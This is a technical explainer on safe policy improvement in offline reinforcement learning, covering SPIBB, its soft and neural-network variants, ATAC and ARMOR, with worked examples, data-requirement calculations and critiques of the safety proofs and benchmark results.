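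The factor in front converts a one-step error into an error in value. Errors accumulate over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 20 at γ = 0.95. The model may also overestimate the new policy's value while underestimating the baseline's, which doubles the possible error in the comparison.

The last bracket is the gain the model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline obeys the copying rule and so the algorithm can always choose it. If the predicted gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a real improvement.

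Raising the threshold N∧ shrinks the first term, which halves when N∧ quadruples, but leaves less room for gain because more pairs fall into the bootstrapped set. The user can choose N∧, whereas the bound for unconstrained learning depends on how often the rarest pair appears in the log.

The bound does not depend on rare pairs because the proof divides each run into blocks. Each block begins with a well-recorded action and continues through any bootstrapped actions until the next well-recorded one. After the first action of a block, the new policy behaves exactly like the baseline until the block ends. A log collected by the baseline therefore contains these blocks in the right proportions, with at least N∧ examples of each starting pair. If another policy collected the log, the proportions could be wrong, and this argument would fail.

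The theorem's bound also avoids the exponential growth with run length that affects importance sampling. For a fixed V_max, its first term grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Simão and colleagues point out that V_max can grow at the same rate, which would make the growth quadratic. But SPIBB needs a finite set of states whose visits it can count, although Laroche and colleagues built a neural-network version that works with approximate counts.

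### How SPIBB did on the grid

Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB and several other methods on the 25-state grid where unconstrained learning had proved unreliable, using logs of 10 to 10,000 runs. They reported the mean value of the trained policies and the *1%-CVaR*, the average over the worst 1% of the 100,000 repetitions.

On average, the relaxed variant was one of the two best methods, and SPIBB was close behind. The relaxed variant's 1%-CVaR stayed above the baseline for every log size. SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline only with a low threshold and logs of 10 runs. With a threshold of 20, both versions changed the baseline policy less on small logs but still came close to the optimum on large ones.

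The other method with a top average was a reward-adjusted learner, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions. It produced some very bad policies from small logs, and its results depended heavily on the penalty coefficient. It worked well at 0.003, but behaved like unconstrained learning at 0.002 and avoided the goal at 0.004. A standard robust method, which maximises a policy's own worst-case value, did worse than unconstrained learning. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most records, and ignored the goal.

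The high-confidence test, in its t-test form, was nearly safe but remained well short of the optimum on average. Its best compromise between mean and safety came at δ = 0.9, which allows a failure probability of up to 90%. At that setting, the multiplier in the t-test is about −1.28 for a large sample, so the "lower" bound is above the average and the test rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it. At δ = 1, the mean was higher still, but the policies learned from small logs were strongly unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that SPIBB performed better than a version of the test with almost no statistical protection, but not how it compares with the test at the conventional δ = 0.05.

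SPIBB's theorem doesn't explain its good results on the grid either. With a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, but the baseline's value is 0.4 and no policy there can score below 0, so the largest possible loss is 0.4. The researchers also tuned the other methods by testing the trained policies in the true environment, which an organisation with only a log cannot do.

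The relaxed variant outperformed SPIBB, even though only SPIBB has a proof. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which tends to take better-than-average actions. An action it rarely takes is therefore probably a poor one, and dropping it usually helps. When a random policy collected the data instead, SPIBB slightly outperformed the relaxed variant. Both still did better than the other methods, but they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 runs or fewer.

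### An error budget instead of a threshold

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. At N∧ = 20, an action with 19 records must keep its baseline probability, while an action with 20 can take over all the probability available in that state. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget ε (epsilon) for each state:

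sum over actions a of e(s, a) × | π_new(a|s) − π_baseline(a|s) | ≤ ε

Here e(s, a) is an error estimate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. Any action's probability can change, but changing that of a rarely recorded action uses more of the budget.

In the four-action example, suppose each action's error is 1 divided by the square root of its count. The real error function multiplies this by a constant, which only changes the scale of the budget. Moving a probability of 0.1 from A to C uses 0.1 × (0.045 + 0.354), or 0.04, of the error budget. The same amount would allow the algorithm to move about 0.35 from A to B. The move to C has an estimated gain of 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the move to B, so with a budget of 0.04 the soft method raises C's probability from 0.2 to 0.3. SPIBB would never make this increase with only eight records of C. If C's true value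 is 0.5, the move loses 0.05.

Nadjahi and colleagues give an exact algorithm and a much faster approximate one with similar results. They tested both on randomly generated problems with 50 states and a near-optimal baseline. Unconstrained learning and the reward-adjusted learner had the highest average performance but were unsafe. The approximate soft algorithm did better than SPIBB in both average performance and safety.

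### The gap in the safety proof

Nadjahi and colleagues also presented a safety theorem for the soft method. The theorem assumes that the expected error at the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the error at the current pair. At γ = 0.95, the expected error can therefore grow by at most about 5% per step.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption fails even in a very simple environment. A starting state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the log has 100 visits to the starting state and n is 4, each final state receives about 25 of them. Because errors shrink with the square root of the count, the error doubles in one step. In general it grows by a factor of at least √n, however much data there is. Two final states are enough to break the assumption for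 any γ above about 0.71.

The counterexample refutes the proof's assumption but doesn't show that the soft method produces bad policies, because its environment has only one action and no policy can be worse than the baseline. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random problems from the earlier experiments, and for discount factors above 0.6 they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere. When an action has several possible outcomes, its records are spread across them, so the theorem rarely applies in practice.

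The repaired method relies on a second theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues, which needs no assumption about how errors grow. The theorem requires the new policy to be *advantageous*, meaning that in every state, choosing one action with the new policy and then following the baseline must have an estimated return at least as high as following the baseline throughout. The original soft algorithms meet this condition only if they stop after one round of improvement.

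The second theorem needed a correction too. Its proof applied a bound for averages of independent observations to values computed from the estimated model, which are not such averages. Scholl and colleagues instead average the returns that actually followed each action in the log. The adapted algorithm keeps the error budget and adds the advantage condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy then satisfies, in every state,

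V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ε G_max / (1 − γ)

where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. This bound has no factor of 2^|S|, because it concerns one average return per pair instead of a distribution over next states. However, the returns for each pair must be independent. If a run passes through the same state twice and takes the same action, the two returns share their later rewards and break this condition.

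In practice, the repaired guarantee has the same weakness as the high-confidence test on the grid. With G_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, a permitted loss of 0.02 requires a budget of 0.001. Scholl and colleagues used a budget of 2 and δ = 1 when they tuned the algorithm for performance on the random problems. At those settings, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its upper bound of 40 on the loss holds with a probability of at least zero.

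The best performer in the SPIBB family was again a version without a proof. Like the relaxed variant of SPIBB, it counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions on each of two benchmarks, the random problems and a simulated river where a boat must stay close to a waterfall without going over it.

### When the log is the only record of the baseline

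All these methods need the baseline's action probabilities. Simão and colleagues prove that an estimate from the log can be used instead. To compare the new policy with the true baseline, they compare the new policy with the estimated baseline, and the estimated baseline with the true one.

The first part of the proof applies the existing guarantee as if the estimated baseline had collected the data. The justification is that the observed log is at least as likely under the estimate as under the true baseline. This is the less secure part of the proof, because the original theorem concerns a baseline fixed before the data were collected, whereas the estimate is fitted to those data.

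The second part adds an error that no choice of threshold or budget can remove. With a very high threshold, SPIBB reproduces the estimated baseline exactly, and that estimate may be worse than the real baseline. Without this error term, as Simão and colleagues point out, someone could claim that an optimal policy had produced an empty log and receive a guarantee of matching that policy. The error depends on the number of separate runs, not the number of individual decisions, because decisions within a run influence each other, so a few very long runs can leave a large error even if they contain many records.

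In 250,000 repetitions on random 50-state problems with a near-optimal baseline, SPIBB and its soft variant achieved slightly higher average performance with the estimated baseline than with the true one. The researchers suggest that errors in the estimate don't cancel out, because the new policy benefits where the estimate takes the best action too often, while the algorithm can plan a route around states where the estimate takes it too rarely. On very small logs, SPIBB mostly reproduced the estimate, and its worst results were about as poor as those of the estimated baseline. On logs of around 100 runs, its worst results were close to those of SPIBB with the true baseline.

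## How much data do these certificates need?

SPIBB's theorem gives the loss that a chosen count threshold allows. Solving the same formula for N∧ gives the threshold needed for a chosen loss:

N∧ = [ 32 V_max² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) ] × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

The formula leaves out the gain that the estimated model predicts, because nobody knows that gain before training.

### The count for a 25-state river

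Scholl and colleagues calculated this threshold for Wet Chicken, a benchmark in which a boat navigates a river above a waterfall. The river is a five-by-five grid, which gives 25 states, and the boat has five actions. Each step earns 0 to 4 points, with more points closer to the waterfall, but going over the edge sends the boat back to the start. With γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80. The baseline has a value of 29.5 and the best policy 43.1. Shifting the rewards so that values centre on zero gives a V_max of about 20.

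The allowed loss is 8, more than a quarter of the baseline's value, so the first factor is 32 × 20² / (8² × 0.05²), or 80,000. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.8, so each pair needs about 2.07 million records.

Scholl and colleagues report 1,832,114 instead. That is the count for δ = 0.95, so they probably entered the confidence level in place of the failure probability. Their printed formula also omits the square on V_max, but this must be a misprint, since the count would be only about 103,000 without the square. Neither error affects their conclusion that SPIBB would return the baseline on any log of reasonable size.

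Confusing a δ of 5% with one of 95% changes the count by only 13%, because δ appears inside the logarithm. Raising the confidence takes much less extra data than reducing the loss ζ. Halving ζ to 4 raises the count to 8.3 million records per pair, and a loss of 1 would need 132 million.

The whole log must be larger still, because the baseline rarely takes most actions. In this test it chose an action at random 20% of the time, which gave each of the four actions it did not prefer a probability of 4%. If the boat spent equal time in all 25 squares, those actions would reach the threshold after about 1.3 billion steps.

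### Certified bounds and actual performance

Scholl and colleagues left SPIBB out of their test of certified bounds and used their repaired soft method. With G_max = 40 and an error budget ε of 0.01, its certified loss of εG_max/(1 − γ) is 8, so the certified minimum is 21.5 however large the log is. More data lets the policy change further within the budget, but the formula has no term for predicted gain, so this certificate can never prove an improvement.

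They tried two error estimates. One depends only on the number of records, while the other also uses the variance of the returns, much like the concentration inequality in the high-confidence test. They also tested DUIPI (Diagonal Approximation of Uncertainty Incorporating Policy Iteration), which uses the uncertainty in the estimated model to compute a standard deviation for each action's value, then subtracts a multiple of it from that value. If the values are normally distributed, subtracting 2.33 standard deviations gives a lower bound that holds with 99% probability.

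The table shows the certified minimum for each method and the average value of the worst 1% of 10,000 training runs. The baseline is at 29.5.

| Steps in the log | Soft method, counts only: worst 1% | Soft method, with variance: worst 1% | Soft method: certified minimum | DUIPI: worst 1% | DUIPI: certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
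| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Only DUIPI certifies a gain, starting at 500,000 steps of data, where its bound is 7.7 above the baseline. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it repeats the baseline's preferred action in each state.

Besides relying on the normal distribution, DUIPI's certificate ignores correlations between state-action pairs and uses a linear approximation to propagate uncertainty. The 99% bounds held in every run, which is some evidence that these shortcuts did no harm here. But DUIPI did badly in a separate experiment on Wet Chicken, with only half a standard deviation subtracted, and Scholl and colleagues suspected poor variance estimates.

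The soft method's certificate also has a gap in this test, because its theorem requires independent returns. Wet Chicken has no natural end, so all the returns come from one long run and are not independent.

Tighter guarantees also reduce performance. Halving ε raises the soft method's certified minimum to 25.5, but at a million steps it lowers the variance-based version's performance in the worst 1% of runs from 35.4 to 33.2. Raising DUIPI's confidence from 99% to 99.9% makes no difference at a million steps, but at 500,000 it lowers performance in the worst 1% of runs from 37.7 to 35.4.

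### Splitting each outcome into yes-or-no questions

About two thirds of the logarithm in SPIBB's formula comes from the factor 2^|S|, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. This factor makes the required count grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to logarithmic growth by treating each transition as a series of steps with two possible outcomes each.

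Suppose a helpline call sent to the billing specialist is solved with probability 0.5, returns as a technical question with probability 0.3, returns as a complaint with probability 0.1, or ends in a hang-up with probability 0.1. The outcome can also be determined by a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the specialist solved the call, which has probability 0.5. If not, the second is whether it came back as a technical question, which now has probability 0.6. If it didn't, a complaint and a hang-up are equally likely. The overall chance of a hang-up is still 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

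The questions after the first become extra states with no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. The same procedure converts the records in the log. Both steps happen only in the proof, so they change the certified loss but not the algorithm or its policy.

With two outcomes per step, the factor 2^|S| becomes 4. The proof must cover more states, up to |S|²|A| of them, which gives

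N∧ = [ 32 V_max² / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) ] × ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ )

For Wet Chicken, the logarithm falls from 25.8 to 14.7 and the required count falls to about 1.18 million. The saving is larger in larger environments. Wienhöft and colleagues consider an environment with 100 states, four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, and both ζ and δ at 0.1. The old formula requires about 100 million records per pair and the new one about 21 million, a factor of 4.8, although the paper reports a factor of 10. In environments with few states and many actions, the old formula can be better.

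A further refinement replaces the general error inequality with an interval for yes-or-no outcomes. It assumes that every value of the unknown probability is equally likely before any data are observed. This lowers the Wet Chicken count to roughly 870,000. The 100-state example still requires more than 10 million records per pair, which the researchers call "infeasible in practice".

The proof of these lower counts also appears to have a gap. In SPIBB's original proof, each block of a run continues through any bootstrapped actions. Wienhöft and colleagues treat the extra states as bootstrapped, so a block continues through them and can end in any of the action's original outcomes. But they apply the error bound for two outcomes, which covers only the block's first step. Without an argument for the remaining steps, the figure of 1.18 million is less well supported than the original 2.07 million.

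### The thresholds that people use

Experiments use far lower thresholds. Scholl and colleagues used 7 for SPIBB on Wet Chicken and 10 on random problems, after searching for the values that performed best. Galesloot and colleagues used 3 or 7, and Laroche and colleagues used 20 in some of their grid tests. A threshold of 7 is about 1/300,000 of what the theorem requires for a loss of 8.

The next table applies both formulas to Wet Chicken with δ = 0.05 and no predicted gain.

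| Records required per pair | Certified loss, original theorem | Certified loss, two-outcome version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,348 | 3,283 |
| 20 | 2,572 | 1,942 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 275 |
| 152,000 | 29.5 | 22.3 |
| 1,180,000 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| 2,070,000 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The baseline is worth 29.5 and no policy can score below zero, so no policy can lose more than 29.5. Below about 152,000 records per pair, the original theorem allows a loss larger than that, so it rules out no policy. At a threshold of 7, its guarantee would hold even for a policy that went over the waterfall whenever it could.

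At such settings, the copying rule still gives some protection against lucky samples, and SPIBB's worst runs on the benchmarks were usually much better than those of unconstrained learning. But researchers measured this by generating thousands of logs from an environment they knew. An organisation with one log has no 95% certificate at these settings and can only hope that its problem resembles the benchmarks.

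Low thresholds aren't necessarily dangerous despite the size of the gap, because the theorem must hold in every environment with the same number of states and actions, including ones much less favourable than the river. DUIPI certified a gain on Wet Chicken from 500,000 steps, an average of 4,000 per state-action pair, and its bounds held. Much of the theorem's requirement is probably slack in the proof, but the user doesn't know how much is slack in a new environment.

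Wienhöft and colleagues also had to use low thresholds in their experiments. They picked a threshold, computed the loss it allowed under the old formula, and found the lower threshold that allowed the same loss under the new one. On the 25-state grid, SPIBB with the lowest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. Since the researchers say that the thresholds for a reasonable loss are out of reach, the experiment mainly shows that lower thresholds allow earlier improvement, and a user could have lowered the threshold without the new theorem.

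### Pooling records of actions that behave alike

Using prior knowledge better can reduce the data needed by more than a tighter inequality can. On a slippery grid, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. If the user knows this, 20 records from each of fifty squares can be combined into 1,000 records for estimating that chance. Engelen and colleagues built a version of SPIBB that pools records in this way. The user needs to know which state-action pairs have the same probabilities, but not what those probabilities are.

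They also remove some actions before looking at any data. For each action, they calculate the return if every chance event goes as well as possible. If that is below another action's return when everything goes as badly as possible, no optimal policy would take the first action. This requires knowing the rewards and which transitions can occur.

Over 1,024 repetitions per environment, pooling cut the data needed for improvement by more than a factor of 100 on a grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions saved about as much in a taxi simulation and in Pac-Man, but had no effect in the other three environments. A more exact way to find removable actions was impractical because one solver took six hours to show that a single action could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve hours.

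Pooling can make the worst runs worse because a wrong estimate affects every pair that shares it. In three environments, some trained policies fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 removed most of this effect while preserving the reduction in data needed.

Engelen and colleagues point out that every drop stayed within the certified loss, but this was an easy test to pass. The rock-paper-scissors game has 20 rounds worth +1, 0 or −1 each, so total scores differ by at most 40. At a threshold of 200, the certified loss was 41.36, larger than any possible drop. At a threshold of 1,000, it was 19.09. In the taxi simulation, it was about 2,895.

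Even if pooling cut the data requirement on Wet Chicken by a factor of 100, each pair would still need about 12,000 records of its own for a certified loss of 8. Whether pooling can save that much depends on how many pairs have the same probabilities. The river's current and turbulence change from one side to the other, so its pairs have less in common than those on a uniformly slippery grid.

### Removing unsafe actions

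The shield of Galesloot and colleagues also relies on prior knowledge. For every possible transition, the algorithm computes an interval that should contain the true probability. It then uses these intervals to compute each action's worst-case risk, which is the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching a target state or never reaches a target at all. Actions whose risk exceeds a set limit are removed from both the baseline and the new policy. The limit was 20% in three small benchmarks and 1% in a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states.

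With at least 90% probability, every action that passes the shield respects the limit in the true environment, provided the agent chooses the safest actions afterwards. The intervals need far fewer records than SPIBB's theorem requires. In a model with 500 possible transitions, about 1,800 records of a state-action pair would give each of its transition probabilities a margin of 0.05. With 7 records, the margin would be 0.81, so the interval would cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

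Such wide intervals can leave a state with no action that passes. The theory assumes this never happens. When it does, the algorithm allows the action closest to the limit and any others nearly as good, but the safety guarantee no longer covers that state.

Even so, the shield helped most when data were scarce. Across 1,000 repetitions per benchmark, shielded methods generally did better on small logs, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. Part of the advantage probably comes from the prior knowledge, which the unshielded methods weren't given. On small Frozen Lake logs, the shielded policies stayed out of the holes but didn't reach the goal.

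The shield does not reduce the number of records that SPIBB's theorem requires for a performance guarantee. It also means that the guarantee compares the new policy with the shielded baseline instead of the original. If the shield blocks a profitable action with a small risk, the shielded baseline may earn less than the original, and the new policy can then meet the guarantee while also earning less than the original.

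## Do the guarantees hold when the policy is a neural network?

SPIBB and its successors need few enough states that each appears many times in the log. But a robot's exact position and speed almost never repeat. For problems like this, engineers usually use a neural network as the policy, because it can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. SPIBB's proof doesn't cover this generalisation.

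### Counting similar states

Laroche and colleagues adapted SPIBB to a simulated helicopter whose state consists of four continuous numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Because they vary continuously, practically every state in the log appears only once, and ordinary SPIBB with a threshold of 2 or more would return the baseline. Splitting each number into ten ranges would give a finite table, but with nine actions the table would have 90,000 state-action pairs, and the logs had only 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. The logarithm in SPIBB's theorem would also rise from 25.8 in the Wet Chicken river to about 6,900.

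The researchers replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. For an action in the current state, each record of that action adds 1 − d, where d is the distance between the record's state and the current one, or nothing if d is above 1. Records at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 give a pseudo-count of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.5. Any action with a pseudo-count below N∧ goes into the bootstrapped set, as before.

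A pseudo-count can be high even when the evidence is weak. The helicopter flies over a square with sides of length 1, so a record at a distance of 0.9 can come from the far side of the square. A hundred records at that distance count as much as ten records of the exact state.

The resulting algorithm, SPIBB-DQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict the return after each action. The training target for each recorded step is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Ordinary DQN sets that value to the highest prediction for any action there. SPIBB-DQN uses

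sum over bootstrapped actions of π_baseline(a) × Q(a) + (remaining probability) × (highest Q(a) among the other actions)

where Q(a) is the network's prediction for action a in the next state.

In the earlier four-action example, ordinary DQN would value the state at 2.0, the estimate for action C, which has eight records. SPIBB-DQN would value it at 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 1.26. If C's true value is 0.5, ordinary DQN overestimates the value of its own policy by 1.5 and SPIBB-DQN by 0.30. The difference matters because the error also enters the targets for earlier states.

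For a finite table of states, Laroche and colleagues prove that these targets lead to the same policy as ordinary SPIBB, so the safety theorem carries over. It doesn't carry over to the helicopter task, because pseudo-counts don't limit the error of an estimate, and adjusting a network for one state also changes its predictions for others. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) also say, in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that the guarantees of SPIBB and similar methods hold for tables but not when the methods are extended to networks.

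### The helicopter test

The helicopter starts in one corner of the square and should exit as close as possible to the opposite corner. It earns up to 10 points for exiting near that corner and −1 for exiting far from it or flying too fast. The baseline was a partly trained network that chose actions with some randomness. Laroche and colleagues trained 300 policies for each threshold and log size and reported the mean and the 10%-CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of runs.

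Ordinary DQN did clearly worse than the baseline on average, and its 10%-CVaR was the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's mean with any threshold of 1 or more, and its 10%-CVaR with thresholds of 8 or more. The reward-adjusted learner, which did well on the grid, stayed far below the baseline at every penalty tried.

These results are much weaker evidence of safety than the 100,000 repetitions on the grid. The 300 runs used only 20 separate logs, with 15 training runs per log, and δ is a probability over the draw of the log. Even if all 20 logs had led to good policies, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The threshold of 8 also came from test flights in the simulator, and it depends on the units used to measure distance.

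Neural networks add a source of risk that the original guarantee doesn't cover. In a preliminary test with a single log, ordinary DQN produced very different policies depending on the random numbers used in training. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results at thresholds of 4 and above.

### A game between a policy and a critic

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, ATAC, uses *relative pessimism* rather than counts. It scores a policy by the lowest gain over the baseline that is consistent with the data. Petrik and colleagues also maximised the worst-case gain, but they took the worst case over a set of plausible environments, whereas ATAC searches over *critics*, which are functions f(s, a) that predict the return after taking action a in state s. In practice, both the policy and the critic are neural networks.

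For a policy π, the predicted advantage over the baseline is

L(π, f) = average over logged states of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

Here a is the action in the log and f(s, π) is the average prediction for the actions that π would take. A second quantity, E(π, f), is the critic's average squared inconsistency with the log. It compares each prediction with the recorded reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. For each policy, the algorithm finds the critic that minimises

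L(π, f) + β E(π, f)

and then chooses the policy with the highest L under its own worst critic. The setting β controls the pessimism. When β is large, the critic must agree closely with the data. When β is zero, it can ignore the recorded rewards altogether, and the only policy that is sure not to lose is a copy of the baseline.

The helpline's invoice calls, of which the baseline sends 20% to billing, show the effect of β. With unlimited data, the game has these solutions:

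| β | Calls sent to billing | Gain under the worst critic | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 25 | 100% | 0.080 | 0.160 |

At every setting, the true gain is at least as large as the gain under the worst critic, and neither is negative.

### Why the result is no worse than the baseline

The proof is short. Let Q be the function that gives the new policy's true returns. A standard identity in reinforcement learning states that

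(1 − γ) × [ V(new) − V(baseline) ] = L(new, Q)

Because Q is correct, its inconsistency E is zero. If Q is among the available critics, the worst critic f must have a total L + βE no higher than Q's total, which is L(new, Q). Because βE is never negative, L(new, f) is also no higher than L(new, Q). The score the algorithm maximises therefore never exceeds the true gain times 1 − γ.

The baseline scores zero under every critic, since its actions have the same distribution as those in the log. If the baseline is among the available policies, the best score is therefore at least zero, and so is the true gain. This holds for any β ≥ 0.

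The guarantee assumes that the critic network can express the true returns of every policy under consideration and that the policy network can reproduce the baseline. The user cannot check either assumption from the log, as they could a count threshold. The argument also assumes unlimited data and an exact solution to the game.

### Two theorems with different demands on the data

With a log of N transitions, Cheng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss relative to the baseline is at most on the order of

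[ V_max / (1 − γ) ] × √(d/N) + β V_max² d / [ (1 − γ) N ]

plus an error for solving the game imperfectly. The quantity d measures how many different policies and critics the networks can express. It takes the place of the number of states in SPIBB's theorem. The second term grows with β, so "any β" becomes any β that is small compared with N.

This bound requires no coverage beyond the baseline's own data. In the proof, the critic's error on the logged data and its error on the comparison policy have opposite signs. When the comparison policy is the baseline, the two errors cancel, so the guarantee holds even if the critic is poor.

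A separate theorem compares the new policy with any other policy, including the best one. The errors don't cancel in this comparison, and the bound includes a factor √C, where C measures how much larger the critic's errors can be in the situations the other policy visits than in the log. If some of those situations are missing from the log, a further error can remain no matter how much data is added. The theorem also requires a critic network that can represent some intermediate calculations, and a particular β that grows as N^(2/3). The error shrinks as 1/N^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, whereas halving the error in the baseline comparison at a fixed β takes four times as much.

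Neither theorem gives an organisation a usable ζ, because both leave out a constant factor. One layer of the networks in the experiments had 256 × 256 weights, about 65,000. If d is of that order, a million transitions at γ = 0.99 give a first term of about 26 V_max even without that constant, which exceeds the largest possible loss, V_max. Counting weights is a crude measure of d, and a finer one might give a much smaller value, but nobody has computed a meaningful certificate for these networks.

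The working program also differs from the algorithm in the theorems. It returns a single network instead of a random mixture of the policies from every round of training. It uses an ordinary neural-network optimiser, whereas the algorithm requires one with a property that researchers know how to provably achieve efficiently only for simple linear models.

### How ATAC performed

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table shows some of their 2022 results, as medians over ten training runs. "Absolute pessimism" is a version of ATAC that rates a policy by its own worst-case value instead of its difference from the baseline. "Copying" is a network trained only to imitate the log.

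| Log | Baseline | ATAC | Absolute pessimism | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 11.3 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 6.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 35.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 111.9 |
| relocate-expert | 101.6 | 99.4 | 74.3 | 101.3 |
| pen-human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
| relocate-human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

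ATAC beat the baseline on all twelve logs from walking and running robots, while absolute pessimism did worse than the baseline on three. The largest gains came from "replay" logs, which record a robot that was still learning, so their average performance is easy to beat.

On logs from a robotic hand, ATAC did worse than the baseline in all eight cases where the data came from people or from a mixture of human and imitated behaviour. The other offline methods in the comparison also failed in these cases. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy network could not represent the baseline. A person's next movement may depend on what happened several seconds ago, but the network's only input is the current state. If so, ATAC could not fall back on keeping the baseline policy unchanged, as it usually can.

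The low scores for copying on these logs fit this explanation but don't prove it. Copying also scored only 6.6 on walker2d-medium, where ATAC did well, and too few demonstrations could lower the scores just as an unsuitable network could.

The researchers also tried ten settings of β for each log, ran the trained policies in the simulator, and kept the best setting. They argue that a real user could start at β = 0 and raise it until performance drops, because no setting should produce a policy much worse than the baseline. But the user would have to deploy each policy to measure its performance, and would notice a bad setting only after it had done some damage.

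Their data show how often that could happen. They scored policies from every setting of β at many points during training. On walker2d-medium-replay, at least 40% did worse than the baseline, and at least 30% lost nearly all of the baseline's return. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, more than half did worse. Many of these policies came from unfinished training, which the theorem doesn't cover, but a user who has only logged data can't easily tell when training is finished.

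### Improving on a policy that did not collect the data

ATAC and SPIBB both guarantee performance relative to the policy that produced the log. But a company may want to improve a different policy. For example, a robotics team may have plenty of recordings of a robot arm doing other tasks. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extended relative pessimism to any reference policy, whether or not the data cover it.

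Like the method of Petrik and colleagues, ARMOR looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the reference across a set of plausible environments, but it models the environment with a neural network. The set contains every model whose fit to the logged data is within a margin α of the best fit. The worst-case gain of the chosen policy is never negative in either method, so the new policy is at least as good as the reference if the set contains the true environment. This argument does not depend on who collected the data.

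The method still requires networks that can represent the true environment and the reference policy. It also requires querying the reference policy for its action in any state, which is easy when the reference is software but usually not when it is a person. The margin α must exceed a threshold that depends on an unknown constant. A user can choose a larger α to be safe, but this admits more models and leaves less room for improvement.

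Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate ARMOR with five squares in a row. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 at the leftmost square and 1.0 at the rightmost. The log contains only moves to the left, while the reference policy always goes right. An ordinary offline method learns to go left. ARMOR considers models in which the unexplored right side has a high reward, and in those models the agent must also go right to do at least as well as the reference policy.

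But if the right side actually gave no reward, ARMOR would still follow the reference there and miss the reward of 0.1 that the log shows on the left. Where the data don't cover the reference, meeting the guarantee means keeping the reference's mistakes as well as its strengths.

In the experiments, the reference was a policy trained to imitate an expert, and the logs came from weaker or different behaviour. The learned network only added a correction to the reference's action, so a correction of zero reproduced the reference exactly. This avoids the problem that Cheng and colleagues suspected with human data. On all 14 logs, ARMOR was no worse than the reference for a range of pessimism settings, and on five it was clearly better. "No worse" meant only that the confidence intervals overlapped, so a slightly worse policy could also pass.

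Much of the performance came from the reference. On 12 of the 14 logs, the reference was better than the policy ARMOR learned without it. When ARMOR had to imitate the log to get its starting policy, it scored 72.8 on pen-human, above ATAC's 53.1 but far below the baseline's 207.8.

ARMOR can't improve on its own output. More generally, if the reference is the best policy in even one plausible model, no policy can beat it in that model, so the worst-case gain of any change is at most zero. Even a quite poor policy can meet this condition when many models are consistent with the logged data.

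In practice, the guarantee also depends on finding the worst-case model. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if training stops far from the worst case, because the policy then looks safer than it is. With neural networks, there is no general way to check that training has found the worst-case model.

### Testing the finished network

A high-confidence test such as HCPI avoids these assumptions because any method can supply the candidate policy. A neural network can provide the action probabilities the test needs, and Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling gives guarantees even with infinitely many states. A user could therefore train a network with ATAC on one part of the log and test it on the rest.

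Long runs are the obstacle. In the earlier example, each step multiplied the second moment of the weights by 1.2. D4RL's walking and running tasks last up to 1,000 steps, which would raise the second moment to about 10⁷⁹. No log could be large enough to compensate, so this test is practical only for tasks with few decisions or for policies that stay very close to the baseline.

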